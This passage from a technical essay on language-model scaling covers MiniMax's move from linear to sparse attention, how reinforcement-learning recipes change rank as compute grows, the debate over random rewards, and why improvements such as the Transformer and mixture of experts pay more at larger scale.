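A developer who looked only at the first three rows would have found no difference. After fine-tuning, the hybrid also did worse on several long tasks, such as fixing real software bugs (50.2 against 54.7), although it did better on others. These results don't directly test linear attention. They may also exaggerate the weakness of sliding windows, because MiniMax added the windows during continued pretraining instead of training with them from the start. Sun thinks the heads that handle long-range retrieval form early and are hard to change afterwards.

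### Engineering reasons for the reversal

Several of MiniMax's other reasons concern speed and price. Sun estimates that linear attention should become cheaper to run than full attention once the context reaches a few thousand tokens, but only if the software is good enough to achieve the saving. Many linear designs spend much of their time moving data in and out of memory, even in training, which leaves the chips' arithmetic units idle.

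Three problems arise when customers use the model:

- Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding, so a developer can't store its running table as compactly.
- Providers save money by reusing the work done on text that several requests share, such as the earlier part of a conversation. With full attention, they can keep the stored keys and values up to any token. A running table mixes all the tokens together, so they need a saved copy from exactly the right point.
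- In speculative decoding, a fast predictor drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. If the model rejects some, the software must restore the table to its earlier state.

Sun thought all three looked solvable.

MiniMax had already run into a rounding problem with M1. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and the training program reinforces the ones that earn a high reward. The software that generated M1's answers and the software that trained it assigned noticeably different probabilities to the same tokens, and the reward stopped rising. The team traced most of the error to the output layer and fixed it by computing that layer at higher precision. It had not seen the problem in smaller models, but those were also dense and used standard attention, so the comparison doesn't show whether size, design or type of attention made the difference. Since most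 of the error was in the output layer, linear attention may not have been the main cause.

Sun wrote that MiniMax was still working on efficient attention and expected its advantages to grow as texts became longer. Some readers still took Sun's post as evidence that efficient attention does not work in large models, but tscholak (2025) objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax had not claimed this.

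### How a benchmark can miss a defect

Sun's explanation is that the benchmarks of the time were too easy, and he notes that models have since saturated all four. An easy test can hide a multi-hop weakness. Suppose a standard model completes each step of a problem correctly 99 per cent of the time and a hybrid 98 per cent. On one-step questions, the gap is one point, which is easy to mistake for noise. On ten-step questions, the standard model succeeds 0.99¹⁰ = 90.4 per cent of the time and the hybrid 81.7 per cent, a gap of almost 9 points.

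Harder questions do not necessarily help when the models are small. If the two models complete each step correctly 60 and 59 per cent of the time, both solve fewer than 1 in 100 of the ten-step problems, and the gap is again too small to see. The 28-billion-parameter test may have had this problem. The standard model scored only 4.6 per cent on MATH and 18.8 per cent on GSM8K, so a reasoning defect could not have lowered either score by much.

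A small-scale test for this kind of defect therefore has to use problems whose difficulty suits the models' ability. For multi-hop reasoning, a researcher could increase the number of steps and see whether the hybrid falls behind. This requires knowing which ability to test, and MiniMax identified the weakness only after it had appeared in a larger model. Even with the right test, Sun notes, the computation needed for a statistically reliable result rises steeply as tasks get harder.

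### Kimi Linear and Qwen's hybrids

Moonshot reached a more favourable conclusion in the same month that MiniMax released M2. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) claimed that their hybrid outperformed full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. One in four of the hybrid's layers uses full attention, twice the share in MiniMax's hybrid, and it updates the table more selectively.

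Their method, Kimi Delta Attention, first shrinks the old contents of the table by learned factors, so that outdated information fades. If S′ is the result, the new table is

S = S′ + β k (v − S′ᵀk)ᵀ

The table currently returns the value S′ᵀk for the key k. The model writes only the difference between S′ᵀk and the new value v, scaled by a learned strength β. MiniMax's linear attention would add all of v, even if the table already held it.

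Gated DeltaNet, the linear layer in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, works like Kimi Delta Attention but uses one fading factor per head instead of one for each row of the table. *Kimi Linear* compares both with full attention in models trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, full attention scored 47.2, the Gated DeltaNet hybrid 47.9 and Kimi Linear 51.0, according to a translation of the report. These results support Qwen's kind of hybrid as well as Moonshot's, although the Gated DeltaNet hybrid's 0.7-point lead over full attention could easily be noise.

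Another developer has since found that Moonshot's version works better than Qwen's. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points. Because both are linear layers, the comparison doesn't show whether either can fully replace standard attention.

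Kimi Linear's main comparison is also no larger than the one that gave MiniMax no warning. The next table gives estimates of training compute based on active parameters and tokens, excluding the compute used by attention. The last row is the sparse design that MiniMax developed after M2.

| Cheaper design | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Training compute | Full attention | Cheaper design's score |
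|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's linear hybrid | 28B (5B) | 1T | 3 × 10²² | MMLU 49.3 | 49.5 |
| Kimi Linear | 48B (3B) | 1.4T | 2.5 × 10²² | MMLU-Pro 47.2 | 51.0 |
| MiniMax Sparse Attention | 109B (6B) | 3T | 1.1 × 10²³ | MMLU 67.0 | 67.2 |

Moonshot has nevertheless used its design in a much larger model. According to Kimi (2026), the company's product site, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is built on Kimi Delta Attention. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* adds that three of every four attention layers use it. K3 makes it unlikely that linear hybrids always fail in large models. Without a full-attention model of the same size for comparison, we can't tell whether the design reduces K3's multi-hop ability.

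### MiniMax's move to sparse attention

Sparse attention keeps the softmax and all the stored keys and values, but each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. In DeepSeek's version, a small network scores every earlier token, and the model attends to those with the highest scores. Unlike a linear layer, a sparse layer can retrieve the exact contents of any earlier token that the scoring network selects.

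MiniMax uses a related method in M3, its 2026 model, which the company says can handle up to a million tokens. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, including Sun, 2026) describes the method, which divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and lets each group of heads choose 16 blocks, or 2,048 tokens. The scoring step still looks at every earlier token, so its computation grows with the square of the length, but it needs only a thirty-second as much computation as full attention. At a million tokens, attention takes 28.4 times fewer operations per token. The measured speed-up is smaller, at 14.2 times for reading a prompt and 7.6 times for generating text.

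In the 109-billion-parameter comparison, the sparse and full models had nearly identical losses throughout training. The sparse model scored slightly lower on BIG-Bench Hard (66.6 against 67.7) but higher on GSM8K (77.7 against 76.2) and on RULER at 32,000 tokens (77.5 against 75.0).

The team ran its longest tests on another version, which it had converted from full attention late in training. At 128,000 tokens, this version's overall RULER score was almost the same as the full model's (72.1 against 72.0), but it scored 2.1 points lower on finding and ranking relevant documents. On RULER's variable-tracking task, where the model follows a chain of assignments through the text, the sparse model scored 96.8 and the full model 97.8. This task is the closest to the multi-hop reasoning that the earlier hybrid had done poorly on, but both scores are so near the maximum that it may again be too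 easy to reveal a difference that would matter in harder work. Lai and colleagues list closing the remaining gap in long-text retrieval as future work.

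## Reinforcement learning recipes that change places with more compute

Most of the changes described so far affect pretraining. Reasoning models such as MiniMax's M1 are then trained with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Developers use many recipes for this stage, and Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that a recipe that leads in a short run can fall behind in a long one.

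### Learning from checkable answers

The model attempts each problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO, a widely used method, subtracts the average reward across the attempts from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in attempts with positive values more probable and the tokens in attempts with negative values less probable.

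If all 16 attempts are correct, or all are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. As training continues, the model gets every attempt right on more of the problems, and it may still get every attempt wrong on the hardest ones. This is probably one reason the gains taper off.

Reinforcement learning can take a lot of compute. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of it to train R1-Zero (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), which was 3.75 per cent of the model's pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

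### Fitting a curve with a ceiling

Khatri's team, most of whom did the work at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the study. They trained mainly an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems and kept another 1,000 for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times, and the team recorded the share of correct answers, called the pass rate. They fitted it with

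R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is compute in GPU-hours, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. On a logarithmic compute axis, the curve is S-shaped. The formula can also be written as

(R − R₀) / (A − R) = (C/M)^B

so the gain already made, divided by the gain still to come, grows as a power of compute.

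Scaling laws for pretraining use a power law, which here would be R = A − D/C^B, with D a constant. The power law and the S-shaped curve agree once C is much larger than M, but they behave very differently when fitted to the early part of a run. In the longest run, the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 1.0, and one fitted from 5,000 hours onwards predicted 0.74. The S-shaped curve predicted 0.645 with either starting point.

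The team usually fitted the S-shaped curve without the first 1,500 hours of training, when the pass rate rises quickly and almost in a straight line. The curve therefore describes the later part of training better than the beginning.

### Two invented recipes

Suppose that two recipes both start at a pass rate of 0.30 and have B = 1, so that

reward = 0.30 + (A − 0.30) / (1 + M/C)

Recipe 1 has a ceiling of 0.55 and M = 1,000. Recipe 2 has a ceiling of 0.65 and M = 4,000. The last column of the table shows recipe 2's compute multiplier relative to recipe 1.

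| GPU-hours | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Multiplier of recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.425 | 0.370 | 0.39 |
| 4,000 | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.58 |
| 6,500 | 0.517 | 0.517 | 1.00 |
| 9,000 | 0.525 | 0.542 | 3.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.548 | 0.637 | none |

Recipe 1 leads until 6,500 hours. At 10,000 hours, recipe 2 reaches 0.55, which recipe 1 could not match with any amount of compute, so from then on the multiplier has no finite value. No single multiplier can describe the difference between two recipes with different ceilings.

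A researcher who compared the two recipes at 1,000 hours would find recipe 1 clearly better and wrongly choose it. Running more random seeds would only make the researcher more confident in that choice.

### Choices that raise the ceiling

Khatri's team first changed one part of a baseline recipe at a time, in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Two changes raised the estimated ceiling substantially. Calculating the output layer at higher precision, as MiniMax had done for M1, raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The other change was to replace the loss function of DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, with either of two newer ones, CISPO or GSPO.

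Other choices mainly affected speed. These included how the program averages the loss over answers of different lengths, how it normalises the rewards, and whether the chips that generate answers keep working while others update the model.

The team then combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 hours. All the ceilings now fell within 0.02 of one another, which is the margin of error the team estimated from three identical runs. Even removing the precision fix or restoring DAPO's loss barely changed the ceiling. Whether a choice raises the ceiling therefore depends on the rest of the recipe.

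DAPO's performance ceiling depended on its clipping threshold, which limits how far one update can raise a token's probability. An untuned DAPO baseline could therefore look inferior, and a longer run wouldn't reveal that poor tuning was the cause.

ScaleRL reached a higher ceiling with longer answers, larger batches and a larger model, the mixture-of-experts Llama 4 Scout, which has 17 billion active parameters.

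| Version of ScaleRL | M (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 768 answers per batch, up to about 14,000 tokens each | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Answers of up to about 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| 2,048 answers per batch | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

The second and third rows are real examples of recipes changing places. If the starting pass rate is between 0.2 and 0.4, these parameters imply that the larger batch overtakes the standard one somewhere between 30,000 and 45,000 GPU-hours. At 16,000 GPU-hours, the standard batch would still be ahead by at least 0.04, twice the margin of error. A developer who compared scores at that point to choose a batch size would have rejected the larger batch, which Khatri's team used for their longest run.

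### Predicting the longest run

For that run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The measured pass rates followed the prediction closely. On Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also predicted the results up to 45,000.

These were fairly easy tests. By 50,000 hours, the 8-billion-parameter model had made about 93 per cent of its expected gain, and the fitted curve rises by only 0.01 to 0.02 over the next 50,000. Given the margin of error, a forecast of no further improvement would have been about as accurate. The result is still evidence against the power law's predicted ceiling of 1.0, and it shows that the recipe stayed stable for a long time. The Scout forecast was somewhat harder, because it covered a rise of about 0.03 to 0.04 and nearly three times the compute.

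A smooth curve also can't predict a collapse. When Khatri's team ran DeepSeek's GRPO recipe, it became unstable after about 6,000 hours, as more of the model's answers exceeded the length limit. They found that training usually broke down once the program cut off 10 to 15 per cent of answers. Monitoring that share gives a warning that may not be visible in the pass rate.

These forecasts all predict how further training will affect the same model, not whether a recipe will work on a larger one. The study has only a little evidence on that, and some of it is discouraging. The precision fix made little difference to ScaleRL on the 8-billion-parameter model but improved results on Scout, so a developer who tested only the smaller model could have dropped the fix. With the GSPO loss, training sometimes diverged at both sizes, and restarting from an earlier checkpoint solved the problem on the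 smaller model but not on Scout. The team found no programming error but could not rule one out.

### Disputed ceilings in 2026

Later studies have questioned whether researchers can estimate the ceiling from runs of ordinary length. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, by Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of training on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. One was the S-shaped curve, and the other, which has no ceiling, was a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The two were often almost indistinguishable over those steps.

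The team then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics followed the straight line more closely, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off in line with the S-shaped curve. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics tests but much less reliable for coding and planning. Khatri's main forecasts were for problems from the same collection as the training problems, where accurate prediction should be easiest.

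Cheng and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified model of learning, both curves approximate the same process over a limited range. They cite Meta's report on its Muse Spark model, where training scores rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. This is consistent with the S-shaped curve, whose middle section is nearly straight, because the run may have ended before scores began to level off.

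*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) likewise argues that estimating the ceiling reliably takes a run long enough to reach it. Before the curve bends, a recipe that approaches a high ceiling slowly looks the same as one that approaches a low ceiling quickly. For example, a third invented recipe with a ceiling of 1.0 and M = 8,000 would score 0.378 at 1,000 hours, while recipe 2 would score 0.370, a difference well within the noise. At 100,000 hours, the third recipe would score 0.95 and recipe 2 would score 0.64.

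The same study found that models with lower pretraining loss performed better after reinforcement learning, and that this relationship became more regular with more reinforcement learning. In its 20-million-parameter models, the only size with enough data to fit the S-shaped curve, pretraining loss also predicted the curve's ceiling. An improvement to pretraining may therefore affect the performance that reinforcement learning can reach, which is consistent with Scout's higher ceiling.

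The longest successful extrapolation comes from computer games. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents from scratch in two games and predicted performance at up to 100 times the compute used for fitting. The predictions were accurate for Elo ratings, which they calculated by treating each test level as a match between two agents, but not for the average game score, which can jump or stall as an agent learns. In one of the games, Craftax, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute, and Zheng and colleagues argue that scaling laws won't exist for every environment. Their agents were small convolutional networks, so the result gives only indirect support for predictions about language models.

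### Random rewards and the choice of starting model

A reinforcement-learning recipe starts from a model that has already learned a great deal, so its gain can also depend on which model a researcher chooses. Two models of the same size, trained with the same code, can respond quite differently. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed this by replacing the correct reward with ones that carried little or no information about the answer.

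They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially solved 49.4 per cent of the problems in MATH-500, a widely used mathematics test.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| An answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

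Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers almost never improved Meta's Llama models or the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues also tested two published training methods that use very little correct information. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but often gave no gain on the others. Smaller models were also less likely to benefit from random rewards.

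The team traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to write Python code as it reasons, although it cannot run the code. The model solved 60.9 per cent of problems when it wrote code and 28.0 per cent when it did not. Training with uninformative rewards increased the share of answers containing code from 65 per cent to at least 90 per cent. If these success rates had stayed the same, even a rise to 100 per cent would have added only 11.5 points, so the increase in code can explain at most about half of the gain from random rewards.

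Shao and colleagues attribute the strengthening of this habit to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a typical threshold of 20 per cent, an update can raise a likely token from 50 to 60 per cent, but a rare one only from 1 to 1.2 per cent. Tokens the model already tends to write therefore have more room to gain probability, even when the rewards are random.

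Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argued instead that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer test, both rates were zero. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data, and on these only correct rewards produced steady improvement. They also found that the usual chat format lowered Qwen's initial score, so much of the apparent gain came from getting used to the format.

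*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) also disputes the clipping explanation. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected no more than 0.2 per cent of tokens, and the model often improved more without it. Random rewards also helped a Llama model that had been trained on the answers of a stronger reasoning model. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, before training without clipping became unstable. They conclude that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems, whatever their family. The results do not rule out memorisation, because they mainly used MATH-500 and acknowledge that both the Llama model's base and its teacher showed signs of having been trained on it.

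Other results suggest that the answer varies with the task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two types of reasoning problem but not on the others tested. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and considers it unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

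Whichever explanation is right, a new reward can appear to work on Qwen even if it contributes nothing. Correct rewards can also have different side effects in different model families. When Cheng's team trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same mathematics problems, the two models' scores on many other kinds of task moved in opposite directions. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at a 2026 conference recommends testing new methods on several model families and including a run with uninformative rewards as a control. Khatri's team compared its recipes mainly on one 8-billion-parameter model, so it is still unknown whether the recipes would rank the same with a different starting model.

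## Improvements that pay more at larger scale

In the experiments by Khatri's team, the larger batch looked worse in a short run and better in a long one. Pretraining also has improvements of this kind, including some of the most important in the history of language models. Gundlach and colleagues, at MIT, found them while trying to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Most individual improvements have multipliers below 2, and reaching that total would take about 25 independent improvements with multipliers of 1.5. Their explanation is that two changes produced most of the gain, and that both are worth far more in large training runs than in small ones.

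### Removing innovations one at a time

The team began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component to measure how much it contributes. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and tried at least three learning rates for each version. They compared how much compute each version needed to bring the loss down to 5.3, the lowest level all of them reached.

| Change | Compute multiplier |
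|---|---|
| Rescaling before each attention or feed-forward step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD, an older and simpler optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding instead of the 2017 method | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GELU | 1.17 |
| RMS Norm instead of layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | below 1.05 |

They also built a "Retro Transformer", which reverts everything in the table except the optimizer and so resembles the 2017 original. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one. They report a figure of 1.33 and conclude that the benefits overlap heavily.

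The overlap is probably smaller than the gap between 1.33 and 3.55 suggests. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, while the separate gains come from individual training runs. A footnote gives the combined gain from individual runs as 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55. Either way, these changes explain very little of a 22,000-fold improvement.

### LSTMs and Transformers at increasing compute

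Before 2017, many leading language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries information forward in a fixed-size memory, much like the linear attention layers in MiniMax's hybrids.

Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 to 20.5 million, and tuned the learning rate separately for each family. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted the rest as a function of compute C, in FLOP:

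Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the baseline's as compute grows. When a new design has scaling exponent q and the baseline has exponent p, the compute multiplier grows with compute C as C^(q/p − 1). Here that is about C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute raises the Transformer's multiplier by a factor of about 2.4. On the fitted curves, the multiplier was 7.9 at around 10¹⁵ FLOP and 29 at around 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

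AdamW's advantage over SGD stayed about the same as models grew. The modern and Retro Transformers had exponents of 0.093 and 0.089, which the team treats as practically equal. If the small difference between them is real, the benefit of the modern components would roughly double between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOP. By comparison, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow several hundredfold over the same range.

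### Kaplan's and Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data

The second scale-dependent change is in how a developer divides the compute budget, not in the model's design. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger model. The 2022 Chinchilla study recommended increasing parameters and training tokens at about the same rate.

Kaplan's rule was itself derived from small models and did not hold at larger scale. Later researchers attributed this to the small size of his models, his decision not to count token-embedding parameters, and his use of a fixed-length warm-up in every training run.

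Gundlach and colleagues estimated the effect of the error by assuming that Chinchilla's loss formula is correct and calculating the loss of a model trained by Kaplan's rule, under which parameters grow as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27. The next table applies their formulas.

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters under Kaplan's rule | Tokens under Kaplan's rule | Compute multiplier of Chinchilla's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
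| 10¹⁸ | 50 million | 3.3 billion | 1.1 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion | 12 billion | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 41 billion | 40 billion | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion | 140 billion | 18 |

At 10²⁴ FLOP, Kaplan's rule would produce a model with more than eight parameters per training token. The calculation estimates how much compute a developer would waste by following the rule exactly. The team can't estimate how much the industry wasted, because it doesn't know which rule the developers of many historical models used.

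### From 91 to 88 per cent

To reconstruct the total gain, the team extended all these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, replacing the LSTM with a Transformer trained by Kaplan's rule accounts for a factor of 352, and switching to Chinchilla's rule accounts for another 3.7. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6, mainly a factor of 2 for mixture of experts that the team took from other studies. Multiplying these factors gives a total gain of about 3,360.

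The gains multiply, so the team measures each one's share by its logarithm. The Transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the reconstructed gain, the rebalancing for 16 per cent and everything else for 12 per cent, so the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88 per cent.

An earlier version of the study gave 91 per cent. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* explains that this figure came from extrapolating to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which it called the 2025 compute frontier. Epoch AI points out that this frontier is a trend line through notable models. The largest training run for which Epoch had published an estimate by then used about 2,500 times that much compute.

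Both percentages depend on a long extrapolation, because the LSTM runs ended near 10¹⁷ FLOP and even the current version extends their curve by about five orders of magnitude. To test the effect of this, the team varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction. When they held the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where they had data, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they varied the exponent and left the other constant alone, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain, so the broad conclusion is more reliable than the estimate of the total.

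A better LSTM could also narrow the gap. Training passed errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, which makes it hard for an LSTM to learn longer connections, and the team found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs. However, the team's estimate of 77 for 2017 levels of compute is only somewhat above two earlier estimates, one of 60 and the other of 20 to 50.

The reconstruction largely leaves out training data. Epoch AI thinks better data may explain much of the recent progress, partly because models kept improving in a year when training compute barely grew. If so, the Transformer and the rebalancing could account for a smaller share of all progress, even if their benefits depend on scale as much as the team believes.

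### How the baseline changes the rate of progress

Scale dependence also makes it hard to say how fast algorithms are improving. Suppose a company trains a new mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with a growing compute budget but never changes the design. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the model's efficiency would rise by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but would stay at twice that of a dense Transformer. The growth relative to the LSTM comes only from the larger budgets, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with compute.

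An observer who always compares new models with LSTMs could therefore report exponential progress indefinitely, even if nobody had any new ideas. Conversely, someone who tests every innovation at one small scale would miss most of the Transformer's value.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) estimates the size of this effect, using the earlier version of the MIT study. With the historical growth in compute, algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, they would have become only 155 times as efficient. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7, and almost all of the progress at that fixed scale would still have come from the Transformer.

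The zero growth rate in the company example depends on mixture of experts providing the same benefit at every scale. The evidence on that has changed substantially since 2022.

### A predicted decline in mixture of experts

*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to forecast how much mixture of experts would help large models. The team, mostly at DeepMind, trained 168 models with up to 512 experts, using three methods to choose an expert for each token. Adding experts helped at every model size they tried, but helped less as the models grew.

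Leaving out a correction for very small and very large numbers of experts, their scaling law is

log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters that process any one token, and E is the number of experts. The benefit of adding experts depends on b + c log N, which is negative as long as they lower the loss. For the best of the three methods, b was −0.108 and c was 0.009. Since c is positive, the benefit shrinks as N grows, and it disappears when log N = −b/c = 12, or at about a trillion parameters.

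Clark and colleagues used unrounded values to calculate a cutoff of 937 billion parameters for the best method. The other two methods had cutoffs of 85 and 83 billion. These predictions are very sensitive to c. Any value between 0.0085 and 0.0095 rounds to 0.009, but the best method's cutoff is about 5 trillion parameters if c is 0.0085 and about 230 billion if c is 0.0095.

The bigger problem is that every model was trained on 130 billion tokens, regardless of size. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, got almost 9,000 tokens per parameter, while a model at the 937-billion cutoff would get one token for every seven parameters. Extra experts make a shortage of text worse, because each expert learns only from the tokens it receives. With 128 experts and one expert per token, each would get about a billion tokens. The law may therefore describe what happens when models have too little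 data for their size. Clark and colleagues warned that the cutoffs depended heavily on the number of training tokens and should rise with more of them.

Their experts were also coarse. Each was a full-sized copy of the feed-forward network, and a token normally used one. Later designs divide the network into many narrow experts and use several per token, which allows far more combinations. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines granularity as twice the width of the model divided by the width of an expert, so a conventional full-sized expert has a granularity of 0.5. It finds that the best values are between 8 and 12, which means experts 16 to 24 times narrower than the conventional size.

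Coarse experts probably reduced the gains that the DeepMind team measured, but they are a weaker explanation for why those gains declined with model size. Tian and colleagues found that the effect of granularity did not depend on the compute budget. If that also holds for very coarse experts, using them would have reduced the benefit by a similar proportion at every size. The fixed amount of training text would then be the main reason the benefit appeared to vanish.

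### The gain when data grows too

Tian and colleagues, at Ant Group, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They first searched for the best learning rate and batch size at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, separately for dense and mixture-of-experts models. The mixture-of-experts models did best with larger batches, which makes sense because each expert sees only part of a batch. They also did best with fewer active parameters and more text than dense models with the same budget, so fixing the number of tokens puts them at a disadvantage relative to dense models.

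With these settings, the compute multiplier of mixture of experts over a dense model increased as a power law with the training budget, and also increased as the model used a smaller fraction of its experts for each token. For a design with a granularity of 12 that activates 3.1 per cent of its experts, the fitted law predicted a multiplier above 7 at 10²² FLOP.

The team tested this by training a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters and Ling-mini-beta, a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active, on the same trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta used about a seventh of the compute but finished with a lower training loss and slightly better downstream results. This is a good test of the predicted size of the gain at one scale, but confirming that the gain keeps rising would require a second pair of models trained with a different amount of compute. Ling-mini-beta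 also reduces only computation, since it has almost three times as many parameters to store as the dense model.

Forethought cites another study of narrow experts, which also estimated that the multiplier rises with compute. Its estimate of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP is nearly three times the Ant Group's figure, even though it is for a hundredth of the compute.

The MIT reconstruction used a constant factor of 2. Replacing it with 7 would raise the total gain at 2023 levels of compute from 3,360 to about 11,800, and the scale-dependent share from 88 to about 97 per cent. The substitution isn't quite fair, because Ling-mini-beta's design is newer than 2023, but it shows that 88 per cent may be too low.

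The DeepMind team trained a large number of models at several sizes, found a formula that fitted them well, and warned that results from a single size cannot be extrapolated. Their forecast still got the direction wrong for models trained on enough text, because the experiment increased only model size, while real training runs also increase the amount of text. Tay's comparison of ten architectures and the Tencent team's test at 3 billion parameters also kept the amount of text fixed, so the trends they found with size may not hold for developers who increase both model size and text.

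### Whether small tests could have found the largest advances

If the best improvements are worth most at large scale, researchers with small budgets might never discover them. Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter, that the largest advances so far needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. He divides advances into compute-independent ones, which already help small models, and compute-dependent ones, which give little benefit or do harm until the compute budget is large. He estimates that compute-dependent advances, mainly the Transformer and designs derived from it, produced perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain.

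His group's experiments offer little support for that conclusion. They tested several changes on one model of about 165 million parameters. Layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way of calculating attention, together gave a multiplier of about 3.5. Josephson reports an experimental result for only one compute-dependent change, multi-query attention, which had a training multiplier of 1. He acknowledges that his classification relied partly on published literature and that his group did not test the changes at several sizes.

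Multi-query attention is also a poor example. It makes all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values instead of storing a set for each head. In a layer like those in MiniMax's hybrid, with 64 heads and vectors of 128 numbers, this reduces storage from 16,384 numbers per token to 256. The main benefit is the memory saved when a model generates text, which a test of training loss could not detect. A developer can calculate that saving for a model of any size without training one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes multi-query attention as an advance that made long texts practical but reduced quality somewhat, a loss that later designs mostly recovered.

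Readers of the post objected that the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention first appeared in papers whose final runs used only around 10¹⁹ FLOP. One modern chip can do that much computation in less than a day, and the largest training runs use tens of millions of times as much. On this view, Josephson confuses whether an improvement gives the same gain at every scale with whether a researcher can recognise it from small experiments. A gain that rises from 8 to 300, for example, varies greatly with scale but is easy to spot at either end.

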